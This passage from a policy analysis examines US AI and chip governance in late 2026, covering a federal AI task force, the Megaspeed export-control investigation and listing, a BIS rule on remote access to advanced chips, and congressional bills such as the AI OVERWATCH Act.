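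At its first meeting, in mid-October, the group adopted the charter and asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study three areas of risk. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists these as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. Sacks, a leading critic of release limits, co-chairs the council and is an outside participant in the task force, so he will help supply the evidence on whether such limits are needed. Clayton told CNBC that the group had set out "a protocol and path" for carrying out the accord. If officials start checking whether companies hire auditors and set up board committees, the accord could become stricter in practice than its text.

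The Justice Department then created its own task force in an October 13 memorandum that it released on November 5. The group coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main contact for Clayton's task force. Prosecutors may have to notify the group, if it asks, before they open an AI investigation or seek charges, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Coordination could keep offices from taking conflicting positions, but it also gives political appointees early notice of cases against AI companies.

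### Companies ask for binding rules

Developers complained mainly that the government was unpredictable that summer. Gold reported that its seemingly haphazard treatment of new models had led to widespread industry calls for more consistent regulation. OpenAI asked for binding federal rules, and the accord's signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

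A statute could specify in advance which models need a review, how long the review takes and how a developer can appeal. It would also bind competitors that might otherwise save money by skipping safety work. The largest companies have more self-interested reasons to want one, since they can afford audits that would strain a small rival, and a federal law might replace stricter state laws. But every developer had a practical reason to prefer written rules after Anthropic lost two products overnight.

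Trump refused to regulate because he believed regulation would slow American companies in a race with China. The White House had credited America's lead partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" at the start of the June order. At the September 29 event, Trump said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and predicted there would probably be no second place. Clayton argued that falling behind would itself increase the risks, particularly from foreign adversaries. Bessent thought developers should take responsibility for their own products, and dismissed some AI leaders' warnings of existential danger as alarmist, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*.

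Speed is a serious concern because a badly written law could delay every release and would be hard to change as the technology improves. But the administration's informal measures also delayed releases, and Sacks criticized them for the same reason Trump gives for opposing regulation. Companies can plan for a fixed review period more easily than for an informal request, but agreeing to one would take away some of the president's freedom to decide case by case.

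The task force's charter leaves room for one binding rule. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group will examine whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards. To impose that requirement, Trump would need a new law from Congress or authority under an existing one, such as the Defense Production Act, which Biden used for the reporting requirement that Trump revoked. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticized the task force for lacking a durable strategy authorized by Congress.

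## The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

In 2026 Chinese AI companies could not buy the best American chips, but they could rent them in other countries. The October 2023 rule required a license to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the company took delivery abroad. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026, that this requirement remained in force after the AI Diffusion Rule was suspended, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a license to buy H100s, but apparently not to pay a local data center to run its computations on H100s the center already owned.

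BIS had treated such rentals as a service outside the EAR. In earlier guidance quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user."

As Chinese purchases fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Import figures can't show how many of those chips were rented to Chinese customers and how many were smuggled into China. Officials worried about both, and in November 2026 a dispute over one Singapore company made the issue public.

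### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed International is a cloud company that began as a spinoff of a Chinese gaming business. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. American investigators suspect that it also diverted chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. In late November 2026 the Justice Department had an open criminal investigation but had not charged the company.

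The Commerce and Justice departments described the Megaspeed investigation in a rare joint statement on November 16, summarized in The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Commerce agents and Singapore law enforcement inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed one of its former top executives. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal case.

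Megaspeed said in December 2025 that reviews by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers. None of the three has publicly confirmed this, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goons’ Tense Situation Room Clash Is Leaked*, the *New York Times* reported that BIS's Kessler had abruptly halted an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. The joint statement does not settle whether that happened, since Justice could have pursued its own case either way.

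Commerce could put Megaspeed on the Entity List without waiting for a criminal case, because a listing does not require proof of a crime. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but for another 17 months other suppliers could deal with the company without the extra license that a listing requires.

### Bessent and Lutnick

White House and intelligence officials had urged Lutnick and his advisers to act against Megaspeed since the fall of 2025, according to an Axios report cited by IBTimes UK. Axios's unnamed sources said Lutnick resisted because a listing could worsen the trade conflict with China. When officials raised the company at meetings of deputy secretaries, Kessler reportedly answered, "That's a decision for the secretary." In May 2026 Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, reportedly sent Lutnick a memo on Megaspeed.

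Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then reportedly confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room on November 5, asking why Megaspeed was not on the list. Lutnick reportedly replied, "I don't know. I'll look into it." A Commerce spokesperson said the two men had no such conversation, and Bessent declined to discuss it.

Bessent made the disagreement public anyway on November 13, when he told CNBC that Treasury, State, Defense and the U.S. Trade Representative had for months supported listing Megaspeed, but "Commerce has the pen," according to Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed*.

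If he was right about the other departments, they may have had the votes to list the company. A majority of the End-User Review Committee can add a company, and State, Defense and Treasury make up three of its five members when Treasury takes part. The published accounts do not mention a formal proposal or a vote. Burris's *Trump Cabinet brawl* quotes Bessent as saying that Treasury had pushed for the listing "at the deputy level". Deputy secretaries can argue for a listing, but the committee decides. Perhaps nobody sent the committee a proposal, or its chair, who comes from Commerce, did not circulate one. The other departments may also have been unwilling to outvote a cabinet secretary who could take the question to the president.

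When a CNBC host asked whether Congress should step in, Bessent said the administration had "all the authorities that we need" and only had to use them. He also said Trump had made clear that China should get no Nvidia chip above the H100. But the January 2026 rule allows sales to China of the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory.

Trump took neither man's side at first. On November 16 he said that Lutnick "might have delayed" action against Megaspeed because acting earlier could have caused a "blow-up with China", according to Hindustan Times. He said that one of the two secretaries wanted friendly relations with China and the other wanted a confrontation, and that he would make a decision. ECRA lets the government use export controls for foreign policy as well as national security, so avoiding a crisis with Beijing is not clearly an improper reason for delay. But delaying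 for that reason means that whether a company is listed can depend on the state of trade talks as well as on its conduct.

#### The listing of November 23

On November 23 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. These were its first additions since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips to unauthorized users. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore unit of Alibaba, according to Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Alibaba called the listing erroneous and denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips.

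Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the NSC under President Biden, noticed that BIS had left out of Megaspeed's listing a footnote it had used for some other listed companies. The footnote extends a listing to more goods made abroad with American technology, as most of Nvidia's chips are. A BIS spokesman rejected his reading and said that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful wherever it was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

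BIS has the stronger argument for the most powerful chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a separate rule already covers those chips worldwide, so the missing footnote matters mainly for weaker ones. The listing also makes a license to supply Megaspeed much harder to get, because BIS now denies such applications by default.

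### What the new rule controls

On November 16, a week before the listing, which affected seven companies, BIS released a 132-page interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. It applies to all data centers outside the United States. The rule took effect when BIS published it on November 19, and the public may comment until January 19, 2027. Its stated aim, as Johnson quotes it, is to undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

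The main provision is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. A seller needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the chips in question. The restricted companies are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Under the EAR, a seller "knows" something if it is aware that it is highly probable.

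The rule applies to data centers in any country outside the United States. A data center in Norway that rents chips to a Chinese company is covered in the same way as one in Malaysia. A Chinese company can still rent chips in Texas under this rule, because chips that stay in the United States are not exported.

#### From 12 million TPP to 758 chips

The TPP of an H100 is, more exactly, 15,832, so the threshold in H100s is:

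$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 757.96$$

A data center crosses the threshold when it gives restricted companies access to 758 H100s, or to a smaller number of newer chips. The figures below come from the National Law Review article on the "new toaster".

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
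| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack with 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model have a combined TPP of about 32 million. A developer that stayed just under the threshold would need about 2.7 times as long to do the same training. Such a developer could not practically train a model at the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation mark of Biden's 2023 order, because 757 H100s would need about 11 years to do it.

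A developer might try to stay under the threshold by renting 700 H100s in each of three data centers. BIS tries to prevent this by counting "linked data centers" as one if they share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", even if the link is only digital. The three centers would presumably count as one and exceed the threshold if the developer used all 2,100 chips for a single training run, but they might not if it used each center separately to answer customers' questions.

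WilmerHale's description suggests that BIS also combines the access of all restricted companies at a data center. Three Chinese start-ups that each rented 300 H100s from the same operator would then together exceed the threshold.

### Duties for sellers and data centers

For example, an American company that wants to sell servers to a data center in Brazil has to ask the operator how it checks its customers and whether any of them has a direct or indirect owner in a restricted country. If the operator can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

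The rule also covers access through intermediaries. A Chinese company could rent from a reseller in Thailand that rents from the data center in Brazil, so the American seller may need information about companies it has no contract with. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing rental contracts may not give suppliers and operators the right to demand this information.

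The duties continue after delivery. If the Brazilian operator later starts renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a license, even though the servers have not moved. American operators abroad are not exempt from this part of the rule.

BIS will review applications case by case, but the rule does not list the factors BIS will weigh. On paper, this standard is more lenient than the one for direct sales, since BIS still presumes it will deny sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese companies. So a Chinese company could have a better chance of renting Blackwell chips in Malaysia than of buying them.

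Data centers that already gave restricted companies significant computing power when the rule took effect on November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. At BIS's 2025 average of 62 days per application, an operator would have to apply by about December 17, four weeks after the rule took effect. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't specify what happens to an operator that applies on time but has no license when the 90 days end. WilmerHale adds that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition such a license would lift for an existing data center.

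The rule has one exemption, for a "commercial recommender system", which is software that only ranks, filters or suggests products or content to users. A Chinese-owned shopping site could rent 2,000 H100s abroad to choose which products to show each customer, if the seller of the chips reported the arrangement to BIS. The exemption excludes systems that generate new content, so it would not apply if the site also used those chips to write product descriptions. It spares online stores and social media companies that need many chips but are not training the kind of model that worries officials. The same chips can also train such models, though, so BIS depends heavily on what the parties report.

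### Five more countries, and the chip factories

The rule separately requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Exports to about 40 other countries already required such a license. BIS will consider how well each of the five countries controls its own exports and works with American enforcement officers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

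Companies headquartered in the United States do not need this license if the supplier reports each shipment to BIS monthly. Microsoft could receive chips for a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor would have to apply. American operators are easier for the U.S. government to supervise, but the exemption gives them an advantage over local companies in growing markets.

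The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Rubio held both posts in November 2026, so the commerce secretary had to consult him. BIS also warned in the rule that Commerce could respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations if governments tolerate evasion, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported. Chips going to the United Arab Emirates generally need a license too, but BIS presumes approval, in line with an easing of July 2026.

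Chinese companies could also get computing power by designing their own chips and having a foreign factory make them. BIS presumes that certain chips made with the most advanced processes are controlled data-center chips, and the new rule gives factories fewer ways to show otherwise. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts that the change will also cause immediate disruption for designers in countries such as Israel, unless BIS has already approved them.

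### Had BIS controlled rentals all along?

In the new rule, BIS claims that the 2023 rule already covered some rentals. The 2023 rule restricted chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now reads those words to cover chips in a data center whose main remote user is a Chinese company with more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the 2023 rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

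This claim is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier guidance that computing power was a service outside the EAR. The National Law Review's toaster article mocks it for surprising companies that thought they were complying. BIS can reply that its guidance concerned the renter's access, while the 2023 rule concerned shipping chips that the seller knew were for a Chinese customer. That argument is plausible for a data center built for one Chinese client, but companies had little warning that 50% was the threshold.

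WilmerHale also questions whether ECRA lets BIS regulate all the rentals that the new rule covers. BIS itself had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it clear authority but has not become law. The rule's legal basis is strongest for new shipments, because a chip leaves the country and BIS has long restricted exports according to their use. It is weaker for chips already abroad, because BIS has to call a new rental contract a "transfer" even though the chip stays in the same rack under the same owner.

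A data-center operator that sued would face the same limits on court review as Anthropic's customers did. But the rule is tied to a physical product that American law already controlled. In that respect it is narrower than the June order on Anthropic's models, with which Lutnick tried to control the use of software that never left Anthropic's servers.

### "Written by and at the direction of"

In an unusual statement, BIS said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the NSC. WilmerHale says this statement was in the BIS announcement, while Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule's preamble names the two as its drafters.

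Treasury does not review export licenses and sits only occasionally on the Entity List committee. In 2022 the push for chip controls also came from the White House, but BIS's own staff wrote the rule.

Bessent, Rubio and Jamieson Greer, the U.S. trade representative, pressed for the new rule while Commerce resisted it for some time, according to CNN, as relayed by Hindustan Times. Greer handles the trade negotiations that Lutnick was reportedly trying to protect, so officials who cared about the truce with China could evidently disagree about how much a new control would endanger it.

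The statement probably has little legal effect, because BIS issued the rule under ECRA regardless of who drafted it. Commerce may have wanted to tell chip companies and Beijing that the rule was not its idea, or Treasury and the NSC may have wanted the credit. WilmerHale takes the statement as a sign of the split within the government. In either case, a department can lose control over the text of its own rule if other officials have the president's support, or if he at least does not object.

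Trump did not present the rule as a change of course. On the day of its release he said that "selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing," meaning those below the most advanced, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. The timing suggests that events forced the decision. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive four days before the release amid scrutiny of his ties to the former Megaspeed executive, and on the day of the release Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi.

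### Reactions abroad and doubts about enforcement

McGuire called the rule "the first good-faith effort" in a year and a half to close loopholes in export controls. Chip suppliers and data centers immediately faced new costs, since they had to trace their customers' owners and renegotiate contracts while the comment period was still open.

Malaysia's position changed quickly. On November 10 its trade minister said the ministry had not opened an investigation into Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, and had no evidence that Speedmatrix had broken Malaysian law. By the end of that week the government was investigating whether companies had re-exported chips from Malaysia. It also planned to make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use. After the November 23 listing, Malaysia said it would tell its data centers not to host or serve any of the seven companies. This in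 effect extended an American export decision to services inside Malaysia.

Singapore was more reserved. Its police were investigating whether anyone had falsely declared where Megaspeed's servers would end up, which would be an offense under Singapore's own law. They said the country does not enforce other governments' unilateral export controls, but also does not condone companies deliberately using Singapore to evade them.

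China had called the spying accusations against the former Megaspeed executive "groundless". CNN reported that American officials were preparing for retaliation over the rule, but that some expected Beijing to wait until Trump's visit was over. They had reason to prepare, since China had announced its rare earth controls ten days after the affiliates rule of September 2025.

The rule's effect depends largely on whether Commerce, which reportedly did not want the rule, enforces it. BIS decides the license applications, reads the monthly reports and investigates violations, and in 2024 it had a single export control officer for the whole region. The rule shifts much of the checking to sellers and data centers, which stand to lose a sale or a customer if they find a problem. The presumption against operators that refuse to answer gives sellers a strong reason to ask. It is less effective against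 an operator that gives false answers, or a renter that hides its Chinese owner behind what Bessent, speaking of Megaspeed's case, called "pass-through shell companies".

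## Congress from 2025 to December 2026: bills, the defense act and hearings

In 2025 Congress nearly passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have limited the president's control over chip sales. It would have made companies offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or another country under an arms embargo. The Senate included the act in its version of the defense act for fiscal 2026, which it passed in October 2025. The House version did not include it.

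Leaders of both chambers and of their armed services committees negotiated the final text in private. The version they released on December 7 no longer included the GAIN AI Act. Members never voted on removing it, so no roll call shows who insisted on the removal. White House officials had reportedly urged lawmakers to reject the GAIN AI Act, and Nvidia had lobbied against it, arguing that American customers were not short of chips. Trump announced the H200 sales on December 8 and signed the defense act on December 18, according to Mondaq's *FY26 NDAA*.

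BIS used a weaker form of the idea in its January 2026 rule, which makes sellers certify that their sales to China will not delay American orders. But BIS can drop that condition at any time without an act of Congress, which repealing the GAIN AI Act would have required.

### The bills pending in December 2026

| Bill | What it would do | Progress by December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Give Congress 30 days to review chip licenses for adversary countries; the revised text also bans the most advanced chips | Approved by a House committee; in the Senate defense text |
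| Chip Security Act | Make companies track where advanced chips are | In the Senate defense text |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to stop selling and servicing chip-making equipment for China | In the Senate defense text |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give Commerce clear power over rented computing | Passed by the House |

Lau and colleagues write that in November lawmakers also took language from a fifth bill, the BLADE Act (S. 5252), for the defense act. That bill had received much less attention than the other four.

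#### AI OVERWATCH

House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on December 19, 2025, 11 days after Trump's H200 announcement. According to the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, the bill would require Commerce to notify Congress before approving advanced chip exports to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or the Maduro government of Venezuela. Congress could then block an export within 30 days.

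The first version covered chips at least as capable as Nvidia's H20, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). But Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* reported that companies could still sell the H20 without a license to buyers not on a blacklist.

The first version would also have ended existing licenses for the listed countries, according to PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*. It would have exempted "trusted" American companies that met rules on security, sourcing and audits, as long as no entity based mainly in a country of concern owned more than 10% of them. Tom's Hardware reports that BIS would have had to deny every application until the administration sent Congress a national security strategy for chip exports.

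On January 21, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a stricter text that would have banned sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Law's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). BIS was already denying those sales, so the ban would have changed little at first, but it would have prevented the president from allowing them in exchange for concessions in a negotiation.

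A Senate version followed on April 30, with two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology*. Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren led it. Before the House voted on its own defense bill in July, Mast's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed adding the act to ECRA as a new section 1758A. It defined allied countries by a BIS list as it stood on January 1, 2026, so BIS could not change which countries count as allies by editing the list.

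The version that lawmakers circulated in November 2026 goes further. It would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them, according to Lau and colleagues.

#### Chip Security, MATCH and Remote Access Security

The Chip Security Act is meant to curb chip smuggling. BIS knows where a seller says it is sending a chip, but has few ways to check where the chip is a year later. The act would require companies to track the location of advanced processors, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Democrat Bill Foster and Republican Bill Huizenga sponsor it in the House.

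Industry executives say that mandatory tracking would discourage foreign buyers from making any deal for American chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. This objection weakened somewhat when Nvidia began requiring customers to use tracking software, days before its chief executive testified to Congress. But Nvidia can reverse its policy, which does not bind competitors such as AMD.

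The MATCH Act would press allied governments to restrict both sales and maintenance of chipmaking machines in China. American rules already restrict many sales of this equipment to China, but Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the most important machines. The machines need regular service, so a maintenance ban would also affect equipment already in Chinese factories. To pressure allied governments, the United States can threaten to apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology, but this could anger the countries whose help it needs.

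The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by December. The BIS rule of November 2026 already covers many rentals, but the act would remove the doubts about the rule's legal basis. A later administration could also repeal the rule without Congress's approval.

### How Congress would review a sale

Suppose OVERWATCH is law and BIS decides on March 1, 2027, to let Nvidia sell 75,000 H200s to Alibaba. The departments would already have reviewed the application in the usual way. Commerce would send the proposed license to Congress and certify, among other things, that the sale would not reduce the supply for American customers. Commerce could not issue the license before March 31. If Congress did nothing by then, the sale could go ahead.

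To stop the sale, both chambers would have to pass a joint resolution of disapproval. The resolution would be "expedited", which normally means senators cannot filibuster it, so a simple majority is enough. It would then go to the president, who would presumably veto it, since his own officials had just allowed the sale.

The 30 days leave Congress little time. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says Congress would have to enact the resolution within that window. The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto, so the resolution would have to reach him by March 18 to leave one day for override votes. Congress could still revoke the license later through an ordinary law, but Nvidia might already have shipped the chips.

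#### Why a vote of Congress is not enough

Congress could once block a weapons sale more easily. The arms export law of 1976 let it do so by concurrent resolution, which passes both chambers but does not go to the president. The Supreme Court ended this method in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, a foreign student who had overstayed his visa, and the House alone had voted to reverse their decision, as immigration law allowed.

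The Court held that such a vote is legislation because it changes people's legal rights. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* explains that Congress can make such changes only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the president. Congress therefore changed the arms law in 1986 to require a joint resolution, and OVERWATCH also uses a joint resolution.

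An override takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber. If everyone votes, the numbers are:

$$\left\lceil \tfrac{2}{3} \times 435 \right\rceil = 290 \qquad \left\lceil \tfrac{2}{3} \times 100 \right\rceil = 67$$

The November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January 2027, according to Lau and colleagues.

| Chamber | Votes to override | Democrats from January 2027 | Republicans also needed |
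|---|---|---|---|
| House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The president needs to win in only one chamber. If 34 senators support him, his veto stands, and there will be 44 Republicans.

The outright ban in the November revision would restrict the president much more than the review would. With a ban, he would need a majority in both chambers to permit a sale, whereas under the review Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale he wants.

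### The record on arms sales

Congress has reviewed major weapons sales under similar rules for decades, and it has never blocked one by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval.

The best-known recent attempt concerned Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In May 2019 the first Trump administration declared an emergency to skip the 30-day review for 22 sales worth about $8 billion. Congress passed three joint resolutions against the sales, with the support of some Republicans in the Senate, and Trump vetoed all three in July. The Senate vote to override the first veto was 45 to 40, short of the 57 votes needed for two-thirds of those voting. The other two override votes had similar results.

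Congress came closer to blocking a sale in 1986, when both chambers voted by large majorities against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution. To save the sale, he removed the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles, which senators feared terrorists might obtain. The Senate then fell one vote short of overriding the veto, and the rest of the sale went ahead.

Congress has also had informal influence over arms sales. The State Department traditionally shows proposed sales to the leaders of the two foreign affairs committees before it formally notifies Congress, and it usually waits if one of them objects. Such objections have delayed sales for months or even years. But no law requires the department to wait, and in February 2025 it notified Congress of more than $7 billion in weapons for Israel while Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, was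 still objecting.

OVERWATCH would probably not have stopped the H200 sales of 2026, which Trump had announced himself. It might have delayed some of them or made officials drop the weakest applications. An administration would not want to defend selling to a new assembler with an empty office, for example, in a Senate debate. If the final text includes an emergency exception like the one in the arms law, the president could avoid even that debate.

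### Should Congress review licenses?

Supporters of OVERWATCH point to the arms law. FDD Action argues that Congress has long overseen transfers of critical military technology and should treat AI chips the same way. The bill would also give members the information in time to use it. In November 2026, Mast published figures on licenses that BIS had approved by May. Under the bill, the committees would have seen each proposed license before BIS approved it.

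Opponents reply that chips are mainly commercial products whose buyers want them quickly. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Say no to veto*, argues that the review would bring "legislative gridlock" into already complex controls and could permanently damage American competitiveness. It says chip companies need foreign customers because the American market alone cannot sustain them.

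The gridlock objection doesn't fit this bill well, because a deadlocked Congress would let the sale through after 30 days. BIS took an average of 62 days per application in 2025, so the review would lengthen the process by about half, which is a real drawback but not a permanent block. The point about foreign markets is also weaker than it sounds, since OVERWATCH covers only adversary countries. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, H200 sales to China were about 2.2% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. Nvidia could answer that it would sell far more if both governments allowed it.

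Opponents have a better argument about uncertainty, which is that a Chinese buyer might choose a Huawei chip if members of Congress could turn each of its orders into a public dispute. Many supporters want fewer sales, so they might not mind.

Gridlock would be a serious problem if chip sales needed Congress's approval. Democratic Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced a bill in August 2025 that would require it. According to Congress.wiki, each shipment of advanced chips to China would need a security review and then its own joint resolution, with exceptions for humanitarian uses and American embassies. Under the bill, Congress would have had to pass at least one resolution for each of the roughly two dozen Chinese companies that Commerce approved for the H200, which would have been close to a ban in practice.

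*Made in the U.S.A* (Giroti, 2026) proposes the approval model for arms sales as a way to restore "democratic guardrails". Requiring approval gives Congress real power because the president cannot use a veto to push a sale through. A low threshold would also make Congress responsible for thousands of decisions, so the model would work better for a few large sales than for routine licenses.

### The defense act for fiscal 2027

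In July 2026 the three bills seemed likely to become part of the next defense act. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that senators would include OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security in their version of the act. The Chinese embassy warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains.

The House passed its version on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, mostly along party lines, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In the Senate, a motion to begin debate had failed on July 14, when it received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Senate Democrats, including those who wanted the tighter chip controls in the bill, voted against the motion. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited Trump's military actions involving Iran and the bill's overall cost, not chips.

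*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that in mid-October the Senate text was still the one its Armed Services Committee had written. Reports then appeared about the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive. Sponsors from both parties called for all three bills to stay in the defense act.

Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader and likely next speaker, said his party would "work hard" to keep the Senate's chip provisions. On November 12 the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, said he favored limits on China's access to the technology and saw "a developing consensus in Congress," Reuters reported. Neither committed to a particular text.

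The White House also took part in the drafting. On November 9 Mast said the White House had added provisions to OVERWATCH against Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centers, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Officials gave technical comments on MATCH but did not endorse it. A week after Mast's statement, BIS published its own rule on overseas data centers. The administration may have wanted Congress to strengthen the legal basis for that rule, and may also have wanted to influence a bill it expected to pass anyway.

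Chris McGuire, the former NSC official, urged members to vote on the three bills separately, according to Hindustan Times. Negotiators often trade provisions in and out of the defense act, as they did with GAIN AI, and a separate vote would show each member's position. But a separate bill needs its own floor time in the Senate, and the president can veto it without also rejecting the defense act.

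By December 3, negotiators were reportedly waiting for Trump to approve the chip provisions. As of December 4, 2026, Congress had not passed a final defense act, and the outcome of the three bills was undecided.

Congress did not legally need Trump's approval in advance. When he vetoed the defense act in December 2020, both chambers overrode him within ten days, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Many Republicans would not give up the act to support him. Chip limits are therefore more likely to survive a veto in the defense act than in a joint resolution about one sale. But in 2026 Republican leaders controlled what went into the bill, and they had a reason to avoid an open fight with Trump.

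The president also benefits from the timing. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If the defense act reaches him after December 22, his ten days to sign or veto it will not have run out before Congress ends. He could then let the act die by not signing it, and Congress would have no veto to override. Any bill that has not become law by January 3 has to start again in the next Congress.

### Records, letters and testimony

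Congress could investigate without passing new laws. In November Mast released the licensing records on chip sales to China, the most detailed public account of the government's decisions to date. House Democrats began investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions, according to Lau and colleagues. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, told the Commerce Department to keep all its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick to testify about Nvidia before Senate committee* (2026).

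House committees also sent Huang a joint letter summoning him for a private interview on December 1, according to International Business Times' *Trump Says He Has No Assurances That Nvidia Followed Export Law*. By then Nvidia's board had reinstated him as chief executive.

#### The House sessions of December 1 and 2

Leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party questioned Huang for hours on December 1, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Mast complained of repeatedly hearing "I do not recall" and "I don't know". Members said that Teter contradicted Huang and left them doubting how carefully Nvidia had followed export law.

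The sessions revealed more about Nvidia than about the government. Neither witness could explain why Commerce approved a license or waited so long to list Megaspeed. The public knows only what members chose to tell reporters, and many of those members had already called for tighter controls. The House Intelligence Committee asked Huang to return for a classified hearing on December 9.

#### The Senate hearing of December 3

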